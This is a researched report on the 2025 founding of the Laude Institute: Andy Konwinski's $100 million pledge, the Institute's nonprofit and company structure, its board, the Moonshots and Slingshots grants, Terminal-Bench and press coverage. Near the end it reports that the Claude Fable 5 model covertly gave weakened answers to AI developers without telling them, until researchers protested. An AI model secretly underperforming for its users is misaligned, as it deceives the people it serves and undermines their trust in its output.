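# The founding of the Laude Institute in 2025 and Andy Konwinski's $100 million pledge

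## Andy Konwinski and the steps that led to the Institute, 2007 to June 2025

The Laude Institute is a US nonprofit that funds computer science research, much of it in artificial intelligence. Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, launched it on 23 June 2025 with a pledge of $100 million of his own money. A pledge is a public promise to give, and does not by itself show that any money has been paid or is legally owed. The Institute operates through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose.

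### Berkeley, Spark and Databricks

Konwinski started a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007. In his first year he worked with another student, Matei Zaharia, on Hadoop, free software that spreads a large data-processing job over many ordinary computers. Konwinski recalls in his launch post, *The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now* (2025), that this work changed his idea of what a computer scientist does. They wrote a paper, but they also added their improvements to the public Hadoop code, where other people could run them.

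Spark grew out of a complaint about MapReduce, the method at the heart of Hadoop. Dave Patterson, a Berkeley professor, ran the RAD Lab, where machine-learning students sat near students who built large computer systems. According to Patterson's *How to Build a Bad Research Center* (2014), one of the systems students overheard the machine-learning students complaining about MapReduce. It reads data from disk and writes results back to disk at every step, which is very slow for machine-learning programs because they go over the same data many times. Spark also splits a job across many machines, but it can keep the data in their memory between passes. Patterson's later history, *The Innovation Engine* (2025), names Zaharia as the student and says more than 40,000 organisations use Spark.

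SiliconANGLE's *Andy Konwinski, co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity AI, launches $100M research institute* (2025) overstates Konwinski's role by calling him the creator of Spark. Patterson credits Zaharia with the idea, and in a letter that the Laude Institute published in April 2026, Konwinski places himself on the team that built Spark.

Databricks was founded in 2013, a year after Konwinski received his doctorate, according to Zonebourse's market-data profile *Andy Konwinski Konwinski*. The company started from Spark and sells software for managing and analysing large amounts of data. It had seven co-founders, six of them with doctorates in computer science, and they had first worked together in the Berkeley labs, according to a 2021 photo caption in Forbes. Konwinski was then vice president of product management.

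Konwinski concluded from this that "breakthrough ideas matter, but only if you ship them", meaning release them in a form people can use. But he was drawing on a success, and Spark alone can't show how often releasing research leads to anything. Patterson's record is better evidence, because he counted his failures too.

### Patterson's model of a lab

Patterson, who shared the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science) and later became founding chair of the Institute's board, spent about forty years starting and closing labs. His 2014 essay begins with eight satirical commandments for running a research centre badly, then reverses each one. Patterson says a good centre has at least three professors from different fields and a dozen students, preferably at one university and in one open room. They build a single working prototype together. Twice a year they go away for three days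 with dozens of outsiders, who tell them what is wrong with the prototype, and nobody from the lab may argue back at the time.

The lab closes after five years. Patterson gives three reasons for the deadline: a US doctorate takes about five years, so the team can stay together; nobody can predict computing much further ahead than that; and success seems to depend more on how many projects you try than on how long each one lasts. He admits the drawback that a lab has to stop just when its reputation makes recruiting and fundraising easy.

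In 2014 Patterson thought eight of his labs were old enough to judge and called three of them "home runs". By 2025 he counted five out of eleven, including the RAD Lab. He is judging his own work, and he ran the labs in one of the strongest computer science departments in the world, but the record would still be good if a sceptic discounted two of the five.

Patterson estimates that the US government spent less than $100 million on all eleven labs, even after adjusting for inflation, and that companies sold well over $100 billion of products based substantially on the results, perhaps more than $1 trillion in today's dollars. Those sales don't measure the value the labs created, because the companies also spent heavily to develop and make the products, and some customers would otherwise have bought a rival technology. So Patterson's ratio of 10,000 to 1 is not a return that a new donor should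 expect.

Konwinski did his PhD in one of these labs, and in the April 2026 letter he says he learned there how to have an impact through small teams, a lot of user feedback, and research that ships. The multi-year labs that the Institute plans to fund follow Patterson's design closely, but Patterson's labs relied mainly on government grants, with smaller gifts from industry. *The Innovation Engine* argues for protecting that public funding from cuts.

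### Where the money comes from

Konwinski's second big company was Perplexity, whose search engine uses AI to write answers to questions. It came out of a small investment fund, CS Grad Ventures, which he and Andrew Krioukov started in 2021. The fund took money from computer science professors and PhDs and invested it in companies that such people founded. Konwinski recounts in *Laude Ventures*, his announcement of a later fund, that a CS Grad Ventures investor who was an AI researcher at Meta introduced him to Aravind Srinivas. Konwinski put money into Srinivas's venture, Perplexity, and became a co-founder. Another CS Grad Ventures investor became Perplexity's founding engineer.

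When the Institute launched, investors valued Databricks at $62 billion and Perplexity at $14 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. By December 2025 those valuations had risen to more than $100 billion and $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Shunned Jehovah’s Witness Becomes a Billionaire AI Evangelist* (2025), and Konwinski, then 42, was a billionaire by Bloomberg's wealth index. *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Databricks raised another $5 billion in August 2026 at a valuation of $190 billion. *Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August* (Dina, 2026) gives the latest figure, about $225 billion, but it comes from early talks whose terms could still change.

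In August investors put $5 billion into Databricks at a share price that valued the company at roughly $190 billion. A founder who wants to give away cash has to sell shares first or borrow against them, and Databricks is not on a stock exchange, so there is no open market in which to sell. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, says that the company will list eventually but that the current ups and downs in AI would make a listing a distraction.

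A gift of $100 million equals about 0.16% of Databricks at the June 2025 valuation and about 0.05% at the August 2026 one. If Konwinski owned even a small percentage of the company, he could afford the pledge on paper when he made it, and it has become easier to afford since. The valuations don't show whether he has turned shares into money for the Institute.

### Two organisations with one name

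In December 2024, Konwinski announced a fund called Laude Ventures, the successor to CS Grad Ventures. The name comes from *cum laude*, Latin for "with honours", and rhymes with "awed", according to Konwinski. He and Krioukov had brought in Pete Sonsini, who had been a venture investor for 18 years and had backed the founders of Databricks. The first fund held $150 million for about 25 very young companies, according to Best of AI's *They Teamed Up On Databricks And Perplexity* (2024), a summary of a Forbes report. More than 50 leading computer scientists had invested their own money. By Konwinski's count, a third of them had founded a company worth at least $1 billion.

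Laude Ventures exists to make a profit. Its partners use investors' money to buy shares in start-ups, and if a start-up does well, the investors get back more than they put in and the partners normally keep a cut. The Laude Institute is a nonprofit that makes grants and helps with projects, and it can't distribute a surplus to the people who fund or run it. The fund's $150 million is therefore separate from the $100 million pledge. Dataconomy reports that Laude led a $12 million investment in Arcade, a start-up that makes infrastructure for AI agents, and "Laude" there means the fund.

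The Institute and the fund overlap much more in people than in money. Krioukov and Sonsini are founding advisers of the Institute. Patterson and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, sit on its board and have also invested in the fund. This is not improper in itself, and it fits Konwinski's view that open-source projects and start-ups are both ways of getting research into use. But a researcher who gets help from the Institute may well start a company later, and if the fund invests in it, some of the people who guide the Institute stand to profit.

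### The paper that came first

The Institute's public agenda goes back to early 2024, when Patterson and Konwinski began writing a paper together. Their seven co-authors were Dean, Finale Doshi-Velez, Sanmi Koyejo, Pelonomi Moiloa, Emma Pierson, the former Stanford president John Hennessy, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group interviewed about two dozen experts, including Barack Obama and the Nobel laureate John Jumper, and published the paper in December 2024, the same month Laude Ventures was announced.

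In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues complain that the AI community is splitting into people who want no interference and people who want too much regulation. They want researchers and engineers to take responsibility for steering AI towards the public good. They assume that progress will continue or speed up, and they focus on how nearer-term systems affect jobs, schools, hospitals, news and science. They deliberately leave aside artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of task.

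The paper's most interesting argument is about jobs. Programmers became far more productive between 1970 and 2020, but the United States had eleven times as many of them in 2020 as in 1970. Farming also became more productive, but the number of farm jobs fell by three quarters between 1940 and 2020. The paper attributes the difference to demand, because people want much more software when it gets cheaper but don't eat much more when food does. It therefore recommends introducing AI first in fields where demand can grow as it did for software, such as education and healthcare, and starting with the drudgery, so that teachers and doctors have reason to welcome it. This is sensible, but the historical cases all involve tools that still needed a person to operate them. If an AI system can do the whole job, more demand may not mean more workers. The paper accepts that AI will probably destroy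 some jobs and that retraining adults has a poor record.

They then set out 18 "milestones", concrete things for researchers to build or achieve, such as a tutor on every child's phone or an assistant that takes over doctors' paperwork. They give most of these a paragraph, but set out full rules for one on retraining workers. It offers a $1 million prize for a three-to-six-month course that raises the pay of people earning $30,000 a year or less by at least $15,000. At least half of those who enrol must finish, at least half of those who finish must get the raise, and pay records must show that at least 100 people got it.

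The paper proposes two ways to reach the milestones. The first is a prize of $1 million or more for each milestone, paid only to whoever reaches it. The paper lists 18 earlier prizes, of which sponsors had awarded 12 in full after a median of three years, and describes this as a high success rate. The list is thin evidence for a rate, because 15 of the 18 prizes come from a single organisation, XPRIZE, while the US government alone has supported more than 1,300 such prizes. The second proposal is to set up research centres lasting three to five years on topics where too little research exists, with the RAD Lab cited as a precedent.

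Cuéllar and colleagues say that technologists who got rich in the computer industry should pay for this work, rather than the government, as they expect readers to assume. They give the "soon-to-be-launched" Laude Institute as an example, and say that one of its first tasks will be to support many of the prizes and centres. This proposal is in slight tension with Patterson's defence of public funding the following year, though the two are compatible if private gifts come on top of public grants. By his reckoning, $100 million is a large sum for this kind of work, since it is more than the government spent on all eleven of his labs.

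The Institute adopted the paper's proposal for centres but not its proposal for prizes, at least at first. Konwinski's launch post describes Moonshots, a programme for multi-year university labs that apply AI to large social problems, and does not mention prizes for reaching milestones. The programme covers four areas: scientific discovery, healthcare, civic discourse and the retraining of workers. It does not include education, for which the paper had three milestones.

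### The tour and the summit

In the spring of 2025 Patterson and Konwinski took the plan for Moonshots to universities because they wanted early criticism of the programme and applications from professors. The timeline in Laude Institute's *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026) lists eight stops: Berkeley, Wisconsin–Madison, Illinois Urbana-Champaign, UCLA, Caltech, Stanford, the University of Washington and MIT.

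The Institute was already working on a smaller scale before its launch. In May, it and researchers at Stanford released Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that scores and compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks done through a computer's command line.

On 18 June 2025, about 70 AI researchers met in San Francisco for the first Ship Your Research Summit, a day of unscripted discussion. At the summit, the Institute opened applications for Moonshots, five days before its own public announcement. Teams would first compete for small seed grants, which would give them the time and money to prepare proposals for much larger grants. The best proposals would then go forward for a full lab.

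## The announcement of 23 June 2025: the pledge, the mission and the structure

Konwinski published the launch post on the Monday after the summit. Much of it is memoir, but it also describes the Institute's funding, purpose, legal form and people, which makes it the closest thing the Institute has to a founding document.

### The money

Konwinski said he was "betting $100 million" that the Laude Institute could help computer scientists do more good for humanity, and that he had "committed $100 million to get it off the ground". The Institute's About page used the phrase "anchored by a $100M pledge from Andy Konwinski". Patterson also mentioned the pledge in the Institute's Moonshots announcement of April 2026.

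Konwinski did not say when he would pay, whether he had signed a binding commitment, or whether he would give cash or shares. He also did not say how much would go to the nonprofit and how much to its operating company.

The missing payment schedule makes a big difference. If Konwinski pays over five years, the Institute gets $20 million a year, enough to run several university labs. If he pays over twenty, it gets $5 million a year, and salaries would take up a good part of that. US courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, most readily when the donor signed an agreement or the charity took on costs because of the promise. A blog post alone would be weak evidence. But Konwinski made this promise in front of the researchers he wants to work with, and he would lose a lot of standing with them if he broke it.

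Konwinski also sought money from others. In the same sentence as his commitment, he mentioned "additional financial support from a growing community of technologists" and invited readers to get in touch if they wanted to help. He gave no names or amounts for these donors. The About page has an email address for gifts.

An anchor gift is a large early donation meant to attract others, so the Institute may end up with more than $100 million to spend, and Konwinski's money may not have funded a given grant. Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Oh Laude-y!* that the US National Science Foundation is also putting $17.25 million into Moonshots. If that is right, the About page's description of the Institute as "funded by individual technologists" is out of date.

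### The mission and its later wording

Konwinski wrote that the Institute exists to support research that advances computer science and "guides it towards more beneficial outcomes". A few paragraphs later he gave a simpler goal, to "get more world-changing research into people's hands".

These are different aims, because getting research to people faster helps them only if the research is good for them. Konwinski seems to think that choosing the right researchers and problems will ensure that it is, and he may be right, but the post gives no way to judge whether an outcome is beneficial. The 2024 paper he wrote with Patterson was more specific, since it at least listed things to achieve.

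He also wanted the Institute to bring researchers together and raise their profile. He wrote that computer scientists should lead "culturally as well as technically" and that more of them "should take the mic".

By June 2026 the Laude Institute had rewritten parts of its 2025 About page. It had changed "independent grantmaking" to "grantmaking" and "long-horizon labs" to "multi-year labs", and had added that it wants to help researchers "make more breakthroughs faster". The sentence about Konwinski's pledge stayed the same. The Institute gave no reason for dropping "independent", and the change may not be significant.

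The Institute also changed its sentence on openness. In 2025 it said that it would "champion open research, open infrastructure, and open discourse". In 2026 it said that it would "operate and support research in the open", which it spelled out as "open publication, open source, and open discourse". The new sentence describes how the Institute itself behaves, whereas the old one described only what it would advocate.

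In their ordinary meanings, open publication lets anyone read the papers, and open source lets anyone use, change and pass on the code. Open discourse presumably means arguing about the work in public, though the Institute doesn't define it. The list leaves out data, which other researchers often need to check a result. It also includes no deadlines or named licences, so a researcher could release the code two years after the paper and still arguably comply.

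According to Laude Institute's *Moonshots*, every team that wins a seed grant must produce an open-source proof of concept, a first working version whose code anyone can use.

The Institute promises on both versions of the page to "build out loud", but it has not promised to publish what it receives, what it spends or how it scores applications.

### The nonprofit and its company

Konwinski described the Institute as a nonprofit with a public benefit corporation as its "operating arm". That company, Laude Research Institute PBC, runs the website on which researchers apply for grants, according to Laude Institute's *Terms of service* (2025), and collects and handles their personal information, according to Laude Institute's *Privacy policy* (2025). The terms took effect on 1 January 2025, so the company was probably operating almost six months before the launch. It also runs the website of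 the K Prize, a contest for AI systems that write code. The Laude Institute's home page advertises $1 million for an AI that can resolve 90% of issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults in software.

Konwinski wrote that having a company lets the Institute move quickly and pay enough to attract top people. The point about pay is easy to believe, because a charity may pay market salaries but has no shares to offer, and the engineers the Institute wants could get shares at an AI start-up. A public benefit corporation can give its staff shares, though Konwinski didn't say that this one does. The point about speed is harder to judge, because he gave no example of something a nonprofit would have slowed down.

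McKay writes in *Databricks Co-founder Launches Laude Institute, Stakes His Own $100 Million* that the launch post also claims the structure keeps "any upside locked into research". Konwinski didn't write that, and whether it is true depends on who owns the company. Any profit goes back to the nonprofit if it owns the whole company, but some can go to Konwinski, the staff or outside investors if they own part of it. A public purpose in the charter doesn't prevent this. It requires the directors to weigh that purpose against shareholders' returns, but gives them a lot of discretion in how they do so.

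Ownership also affects whether the $100 million is a gift. If Konwinski gives money to the nonprofit, it is a donation and he can't take it back. If he puts money into the company, it could be a gift, a loan or a purchase of shares. He would have "committed" the money in any of these cases, even if he hadn't given it away.

The two bodies also have very different duties to disclose information to the public. A US charity normally has to file a yearly tax return showing its income, grants and the pay of its leading staff, and anyone can ask to see it. A private company doesn't have to file a similar public return. Under Delaware law, for example, a public benefit corporation has to report on its purpose every two years, but only to its shareholders. If the nonprofit passes most of its money to the company, outsiders may be able to see the transfer but little of what happens to the money afterwards.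 If the charity's accounts follow the calendar year, its 2025 return was due by mid-November 2026 at the latest, and such returns often take some months more to appear online.

Applicants have little power over the company either. They keep ownership of their proposals, and the company can't use them for other purposes without written permission. But they have to take most disputes to a private arbitrator, and the terms cap the company's liability at $20 where the law allows. Many commercial websites have similar terms, though $20 is a strangely low cap for a site that handles applications for $250,000.

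The job advertisements on the About page also leave unclear whether the Institute or Laude Ventures, the separate for-profit fund, would employ the investors. The Institute invites people to join its "grant or investing teams" and to back research that is ready to become an open-source project or a start-up. This isn't wrong in itself, because a charity can make investments, but Laude Ventures also invests in start-ups.

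### The people in charge

Konwinski named Chris Rytting, K. Tighe, Justin Fiedler and Lindsey Gregory as co-founders. Rytting is an AI researcher who works on evaluating language models. Alex Shaw joined as the first "member of technical staff", the Institute's term for engineers who work inside a research team and write code with it. These engineers provide much of the Institute's hands-on help, and it has to pay them competitively.

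The board at launch consisted of Patterson, Dean and Joelle Pineau, who all had close ties to large AI companies. Patterson, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, also worked at Google, where Dean was chief scientist. Bak-Coleman still listed both at Google in November 2026. Pineau had run AI research at Meta until a few weeks before the launch. In August 2025 she became chief AI officer at Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses.

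Two of the three board members work for Google, which builds some of the AI systems that the Institute's projects study and measure. Few people know more than they do about turning research into products, which would explain why Konwinski wanted them. He did not say whether the board governs the nonprofit, the company or both, or whether he has a seat on it.

Below the board he listed 20 research advisers. Most are computer science professors, but a few, such as Cuéllar, come from outside the field. Five had founded a company with Konwinski: Ali Ghodsi, Ion Stoica, Reynold Xin and Matei Zaharia at Databricks, and Denis Yarats at Perplexity. The Institute grew out of a circle of friends and colleagues, which is important context for its early grants.

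For Moonshots, the Institute set up a separate selection committee of 27 people. Patterson chairs it, and Konwinski, the main donor, is a member. Bak-Coleman, who has studied how companies can bias research on technology, points out that several members were also on winning teams. Four of the eight teams that the Institute lists as winners of $250,000 seed grants in April 2026 included a committee member. The Institute had named the committee in October 2025, about seven weeks before applications closed.

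Top researchers in a small field often have to judge their friends and competitors, and funders usually handle this by having members leave the room when their own proposals come up. The committee may have done this, but the Institute didn't mention any such rule in its announcement, though it praised the committee at length. It should have mentioned one, because half of the winning teams were affected.

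Bak-Coleman's broader worry is what he calls industrial selection. A company doesn't need to corrupt anyone if it can choose which honest scientists get funded. In his example, the sugar industry could fund sincere research on exercise and obesity, which would draw attention away from sugar. He sees the same thing in the Moonshots topics, and says that "workforce reskilling" presupposes that AI will take everybody's job. That goes too far, because workers may need new skills even if AI takes only some jobs. But he is right that the topics favour certain answers. Moonshots funds uses of AI, so a team that thought a hospital or a town would be better off without it would have little reason to apply.

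### The two programmes as first described

Konwinski announced two main programmes, Slingshots and Moonshots. He described Slingshots only briefly, as fast grants and hands-on help for early-stage research. By August 2026 the Institute described it as support for researchers turning their work into "startups or open source infrastructure". Start-ups come first in that phrase, which fits Konwinski's career but makes the overlap with the venture fund more awkward.

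Moonshots had much more detailed rules. The Institute would award two seed grants of $250,000 in each of its four areas, or $2 million altogether. The lead researcher needed a permanent post in a computer science programme in the United States or Canada, two to four partners, and a record of impact, such as start-ups, awards or widely used software. The application was four pages long. The grants were unrestricted, so the winners could decide how to spend them.

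Within six months each team had to deliver a paper setting out its vision, the proof of concept, and a proposal for a lab that would run for three to five years on at least $10 million. It also had to design a benchmark and a prize that other people could compete for. The Institute kept the prizes from the 2024 paper in a smaller form, asking the teams to design them but not offering to pay for them.

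The Institute planned to fund one to four of these labs by the end of 2026. In April 2026 Patterson wrote that the Institute had committed to fully funding at least one, the minimum in that plan, and was looking for other funders to add support.

### The Berkeley grant

The Institute's first large grant was outside both programmes. Konwinski wrote that this "inaugural flagship grant" was "anchoring" a future AI Systems Lab at Berkeley, led by Stoica, Zaharia, Joey Gonzalez, Raluca-Ada Popa and others. He gave no amount in the post. SiliconANGLE, citing Konwinski, reported $3 million a year for five years, with the lab opening in 2027. McKay gave the same figures, probably also from him. Berkeley does not seem to have published a figure.

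The date fits the five-year life of Berkeley's systems labs. The current one, the Sky Computing Lab, followed the AMPLab and the RISELab and opened in 2022, according to the venture capital firm Lightspeed, so a successor would be due in 2027. A speaker's biography on the conference site Sched still described Stoica as director of the Sky Computing Lab in 2026, which is consistent with the new lab not having opened yet.

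SiliconANGLE also wrote that the Institute had "already doled out" the grant. That seems unlikely because the lab was still about two years away, though the Institute may have paid some of the money early. It is safer to treat the $15 million as a promise to Berkeley.

Two of the new lab's leaders, Stoica and Zaharia, are Konwinski's co-founders, and he did not describe any competition for the grant. The group is still a good choice on its merits. It has produced some of the most widely used software in its field, including Spark, and a donor with no ties to Berkeley might well have picked it too. The connection is a reason to want published terms for the grant, but there don't seem to be any.

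The Berkeley grant and the first Moonshots plans also suggest how Konwinski means to use the pledge. The Berkeley grant would cost $15 million, the eight seed grants $2 million, and one to four labs $10 million to $40 million, or somewhat more, since $10 million was the minimum for each lab. The total is $27 million to $57 million before Slingshots, salaries and events. If the Institute instead kept the $100 million as an endowment and spent about 5% of it a year, it would have only $5 million a year. Once it had paid its staff, it could not fund even the low end of these plans over five years. So Konwinski apparently expects the Institute to spend the principal, and "get it off the ground" is probably meant literally.

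### Terminal-Bench as proof of speed

At its launch the Institute had one finished project, Terminal-Bench, a benchmark it built with Stanford researchers. It tests whether an AI agent can do a whole job on a computer by typing commands, such as training a model, setting up a network or finding out why a program won't run. Earlier coding tests often required a single piece of code.

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes how a task works. The agent gets a written instruction and a container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system that is identical for every test-taker. It types commands until it thinks it has finished, and automatic tests then check whether the job is done. Each task also comes with a working solution to show that it is possible. The first release had 80 tasks, all written and checked by people, according to the Terminal-Bench website.

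Konwinski wrote that the project went "from idea to industry-standard benchmark in 126 days". His evidence was that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cited it at the launch of the Claude 4 models in May 2025, days after the benchmark came out. Amodei cited only one other benchmark. "Industry-standard" was premature for a test that was a few weeks old when Konwinski wrote this, but by February 2026 *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, a paper from outside the Institute, was calling it the standard benchmark for agents of this kind.

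The benchmark is more limited as evidence for the Institute's methods. Counting back 126 days from the Claude 4 launch puts its start in mid-January 2025, and Shaw, Rytting, Fiedler and Konwinski all co-authored it. It shows that the Institute's own staff can build something useful very quickly with a strong university group, but a researcher who gets only funding and some advice may be much slower.

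Terminal-Bench also fits one half of the mission much better than the other. It got into people's hands. It measures how capable an agent is, and developers use it to make their agents more capable. That may be good for the world, since people want software that works and it helps to know what AI can do. But the score doesn't measure whether the added capability does good, because an agent gets the same credit for finding a security flaw whether its owner wants to fix the flaw or exploit it.

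The benchmark is now in its fourth major version, released in August 2026 with 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. A new and harder set of tasks had come out in July, and the Terminal-Bench team recorded a score of 34.4% on it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

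## How the press reported the launch and the founder's reasons, June 2025 to mid-2026

### The first articles

Early coverage mostly repeated the launch post and got the main facts right. The most useful detail it added was the size of the Berkeley grant.

SiliconANGLE's report of 24 June 2025 opened by describing a research institute "focused on beneficial AI", but it misread Konwinski's post. It described his four co-founders as prominent AI researchers whom the Institute had "hired". It also called Slingshots a partnership with Stanford researchers, though Konwinski had said this only of Terminal-Bench. The second mistake matters more because it might have discouraged researchers at other universities from applying.

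Gülen's *Co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity launches $100M AI research institute* (2025), published in Dataconomy the same day, is clearer that the Institute is a funder and not a laboratory. But it uses "investment" for both other donors' gifts and the Institute's own grants, which is confusing because the article also covers the for-profit fund. It gives Pineau's old job at Meta as current. It also lists Konwinski as a director, which the launch post does not. If he is on the board, the main donor has a vote on how the Institute spends his gift.

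AiNews' *Andy Konwinski Launches $100M Laude Institute for Public-Focused AI* ends with a note that its writer used ChatGPT to help with research and writing. The article wrongly identifies Konwinski as a vice president at Perplexity, probably confusing this with his old job at Databricks, and adds education to the Moonshots areas. It also attributes to him a plan to fund projects "without obvious commercial payoffs". Konwinski wrote nothing like this, and his own model of success was research that became a company, Databricks.

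Some retellings called the Institute's aim "ethical AI", a phrase that does not appear in the launch post.

McKay, writing for Maginative, was the most enthusiastic, and told founders and investors that the Institute could become a feeder for start-ups. McKay valued Databricks at "north of $40 billion", though investors already valued it at $62 billion. McKay also compared the pledge with the latest AI institutes programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic computer science, and wrote that the programme would pay out over five years roughly the same $100 million that Konwinski was "staking on day one".

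McKay has the size right. NSF announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a hub to connect them, and NSF AIVO (2025), the hub, dates the award to 29 July 2025, five weeks after the Laude launch. But NSF made the investment with Capital One and Intel, as one round of a programme that began in 2020. McKay was therefore comparing Konwinski's whole pledge with one instalment of the public effort. Konwinski had also set no date for payment, so nothing supports "on day one".

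### Is it an AI safety funder?

McKay also wrote that Konwinski "insists" the Institute is not an "AI safety" shop. The article doesn't quote him saying this and the claim isn't in the launch post, though he may have said it in conversation.

The description is still fair. An AI safety funder, in the usual sense, pays mainly for work to prevent severe harm from AI, such as its use in making weapons or a loss of human control over it. Konwinski's launch post mentions minimising risks once, in its summary of the 2024 paper, which excludes from its scope the kind of AI that worries safety researchers most. None of the four Moonshots areas is AI safety.

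Some of the grants may still help AI safety, since safety researchers need good tests of what AI systems can do and the Institute favors funding benchmarks. But a total of philanthropic giving to AI safety should include only the grants that pay for such work, not the whole $100 million.

### From speed to openness

Over the following year, reporters described the pledge's purpose differently from the launch post. The post urged researchers to ship their work. It did not complain about secrecy or large companies, and it treated a mention by Anthropic's chief executive as a sign of success.

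Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) appeared in November, just after the Institute named its first batch of Slingshots. It describes how technology companies used to let the academics they hired keep publishing, but allowed less of it as competition in AI grew. In this account, Konwinski looked at the state of research and decided to put in $100 million. But Semafor's interview was with Braden Hancock, a research partner at Laude and co-founder of the data company Snorkel, so the motive may be the reporter's inference. Bloomberg's December profile gave a personal explanation instead, opening with the doubts that led Konwinski to lose his faith and his family as a Jehovah's Witness.

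In 2026 The Information ran a headline about Konwinski pitching AI researchers "to Not Work for Big Tech". His quoted words are milder than the headline. He says there are "fundamental, societal-level, defend-democracy reasons" for open research to survive, and points to the 2017 Google paper that became the basis of today's chatbots. That paper is good evidence for publishing research, but since it came from a big technology company, it doesn't give researchers much reason to stay at a university. Konwinski had also put two people from Google on his board.

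Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources, went furthest, presenting the Institute as an "open counterweight" to the big AI labs in *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026). In the article, Konwinski warns of "feudalism with better branding", in which two or three companies own the essential resource and everyone else rents it. He also calls the incentives of chief executives and venture capitalists "completely wrong", although he co-founded a venture fund himself.

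Press descriptions of the money also became stronger. At launch Konwinski had "committed" $100 million. A year later Heath wrote that he "is now spending" it, and the notes to the accompanying podcast, Heath's *The billionaire paying AI researchers to stay out of Big Tech*, gave the sum as "over $100 million". Neither source gives a figure for what he has paid, and the amount above $100 million may be other donors' money. Heath also credits the Institute with backing Moonshots labs, but at that point it had awarded only seed grants for planning them.

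### Konwinski's argument

"There's a difference between safety and centralized control," Konwinski told Heath. He argued this at length two weeks later in an essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026).

Konwinski accepts that more capable AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, so limiting access can seem reasonable. But he argues that if only a handful of companies have the best systems, they decide who may work on them and what research to allow. He compares AI with railways, electricity and the internet, and expects whoever controls it to gain power far beyond the technology industry. He thinks many leaders of the labs are thoughtful people, but "good intentions are not a governance system". Some of those leaders share his worry, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in August 2026 that too few people might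 end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026).

Konwinski also argues that openness makes AI safer. Medicine, aviation and engineering improved because people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he wants many more researchers to be able to do that with AI.

His remedy is a "research commons" that would give researchers from different institutions shared access to computing power, advanced models and technical staff. He admits its budget would never match those of the largest labs, but thinks scarcity could push people towards ideas the labs overlook. He also told Heath that an open community could own the benchmarks developers aim for. This is the most practical part of his argument, because a small team has already done it with Terminal-Bench.

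Konwinski's $100 million pledge could not cover the cost of training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), which he puts at billions of dollars. He says the commons would need public money and help from companies as well as philanthropy.

Konwinski has a commercial interest in open models that he doesn't mention in the essay. Perplexity relies partly on models from the large labs, and many AI start-ups of the kind Laude Ventures backs would gain from cheap, open ones. He should have disclosed this interest, though it is no reason to dismiss his argument.

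The essay's main example comes from June 2026, when Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to people doing cutting-edge AI development, without telling them. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and within about a day the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Heath wrongly says that Anthropic also hid its limits on cybersecurity and biology. Goldman reports that users saw a notice when the system passed those questions to a weaker model.

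Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. But the government caused a much larger loss of access that month. The US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and a related model, as Kahn reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and restored Fable 5 only on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Heath's statement that foreign nationals were locked out is therefore incomplete. The shutdown is a striking case of central control, but it doesn't fit the view that private companies are in charge.

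### Checking the premises

Heath writes that the labs paid two or three times as much as universities a decade ago and now pay more than ten times as much, but gives no source. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) has the nearest comparison, between AI companies and government bodies. Senior technical staff in the European offices of leading AI companies can earn $241,000 to $422,000, with some posts above $724,000. Similar roles pay $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU AI Office. At the midpoints of these ranges, the companies pay about twice as much as the UK institute and four times as much as the EU office, not counting shares.

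A gap of more than ten times is plausible for the few researchers who get offers in the millions, but probably not for a typical researcher. The Institute can't close it in either case. Paying 100 professors an extra $1 million each would use up the whole pledge in a year.

The evidence on computing power supports Konwinski's case more strongly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, partly for being the most advanced of their time, so the count mainly reflects who can afford to train such models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that Google spent $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory alone, as much as the US government allocated to non-defence academic AI research. In 2026 NSF announced a further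 $100 million programme to give researchers more computing power and data, which will help many of them but is small next to the cost of a frontier model.

Heath goes too far in calling what has happened to universities a "hollowing out". Academia produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, and it had more of the 100 most-cited papers than industry did every year from 2021 to 2024. Universities can no longer build the biggest systems, but they still do a lot of influential research.

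Whether companies publish less depends on the measure. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six of the top 100 of 2024, according to Stanford HAI, though recent lists can change as citations build up. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and found that the share with an industry author had fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. But those conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so the number of papers with an industry author could still have risen.

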